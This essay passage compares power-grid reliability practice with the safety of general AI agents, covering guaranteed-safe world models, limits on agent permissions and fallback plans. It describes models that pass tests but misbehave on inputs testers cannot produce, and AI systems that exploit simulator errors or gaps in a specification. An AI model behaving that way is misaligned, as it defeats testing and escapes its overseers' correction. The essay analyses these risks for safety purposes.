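**Planning around the rule.** Plant owners study the grid's rules, and some have used them to profit from congestion, whereas a power transformer can't study the contingency list and fail at the worst moment. A narrow AI scheduler might learn to exploit an error in its simulator, but training that rewards only the quality of each schedule gives it no incentive to deceive the operator.

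A general agent could pass every ordinary test and still misbehave. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers a model that misbehaves only when given an input its testers would struggle to produce, such as the solution to a very hard mathematical problem. *Embedded Agency* warns that this kind of adversarial behavior may not appear until a system is powerful enough, so a good record with weaker systems is limited evidence about stronger ones.

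**Outputs.** A schedule has one number for each plant, and a contingency program can test the schedule's effect on every line. Nobody can test an agent's emails and software as completely. Developers can narrow an agent's outputs by limiting what it may do. Google DeepMind's paper suggests that a coding agent might need only read access to the internet and a short list of sites where it can make changes. Each restriction makes checking easier but rules out some useful work.

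Grid operators can see from meters within minutes whether a schedule produced the expected flows. They learn little about rare failures this way, because years may pass before a particular line trips. A coding agent can also get quick feedback by running its program. An agent that gives medical or investment advice may wait years for a result that many other causes will also have influenced.

**Fallback.** If an AI scheduler fails, a grid operator can use a conventional schedule and shed load as a last defense. Stopping a general agent is often safe but not always, since a car, for example, still needs steering after its main controller fails. Google DeepMind's paper points out that a weaker, more trusted AI may be unable to take over safely from a stronger one. It recommends practice drills, but says it isn't clear how to apply robot designers' methods for safe fallbacks in less structured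 settings.

Much of what engineers know about how the N-1 rule fails comes from public investigations of blackouts. The same investigators could examine an AI scheduler if the operator kept its inputs, outputs and software version. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, set similar requirements for agents generally, including logs that reveal tampering and a clear record of who was responsible for what. They surveyed power systems, vehicles, computing and communications and found no standard way to evaluate whether such agents deserve trust. Without one, investigators would struggle to compare incidents or show that a developer had ignored a known risk.

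### Can world models reach open-ended settings?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Their first answer is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. This works for uncertainties that someone has recognized, but South Australia's operator couldn't have allowed for a wind-turbine setting it didn't know existed.

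They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is partly convincing, since such a system would have to predict a great deal. But causing harm can take less knowledge than preventing it. A person can shoot at a substation without the model of the grid that an operator needs when trying to guarantee supply.

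Their last answer, probably their strongest, is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Grid engineers can argue about a line rating or a missing contingency because both are written down. This is a reason to write down the assumptions, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee would be strong enough for a general agent.

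Progress in AI may reduce the specialist work that proofs about even simple software have traditionally required. Ammann's plan relies on AI agents to do most of it. Trust in the result would then depend mainly on the specification and the model's assumptions, which people would still have to examine. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that feedback from a proof checker is much harder to exploit than feedback from ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an AI system can still exploit a specification that leaves out something people care about.

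Dalrymple wrote in a 2024 thesis that most people consider quantitative guarantees for AI impossible or impractical. The case for doubt is strongest where a specification has to define a broad idea like harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without detailed facts about human cells. They also accept that engineers may be unable to write an adequate model by hand for a system that deals directly with people or the world economy. Al-Refai and colleagues found that even in engineering, agents still lack safety guarantees for unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and that designers seldom combine formal verification with monitoring during operation.

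The two sides disagree less about narrow guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in approved places and for a limited time. Such a guarantee requires an accurate model of one machine, rather than of everything an agent might do, and a way to stop anyone from tampering with that machine.
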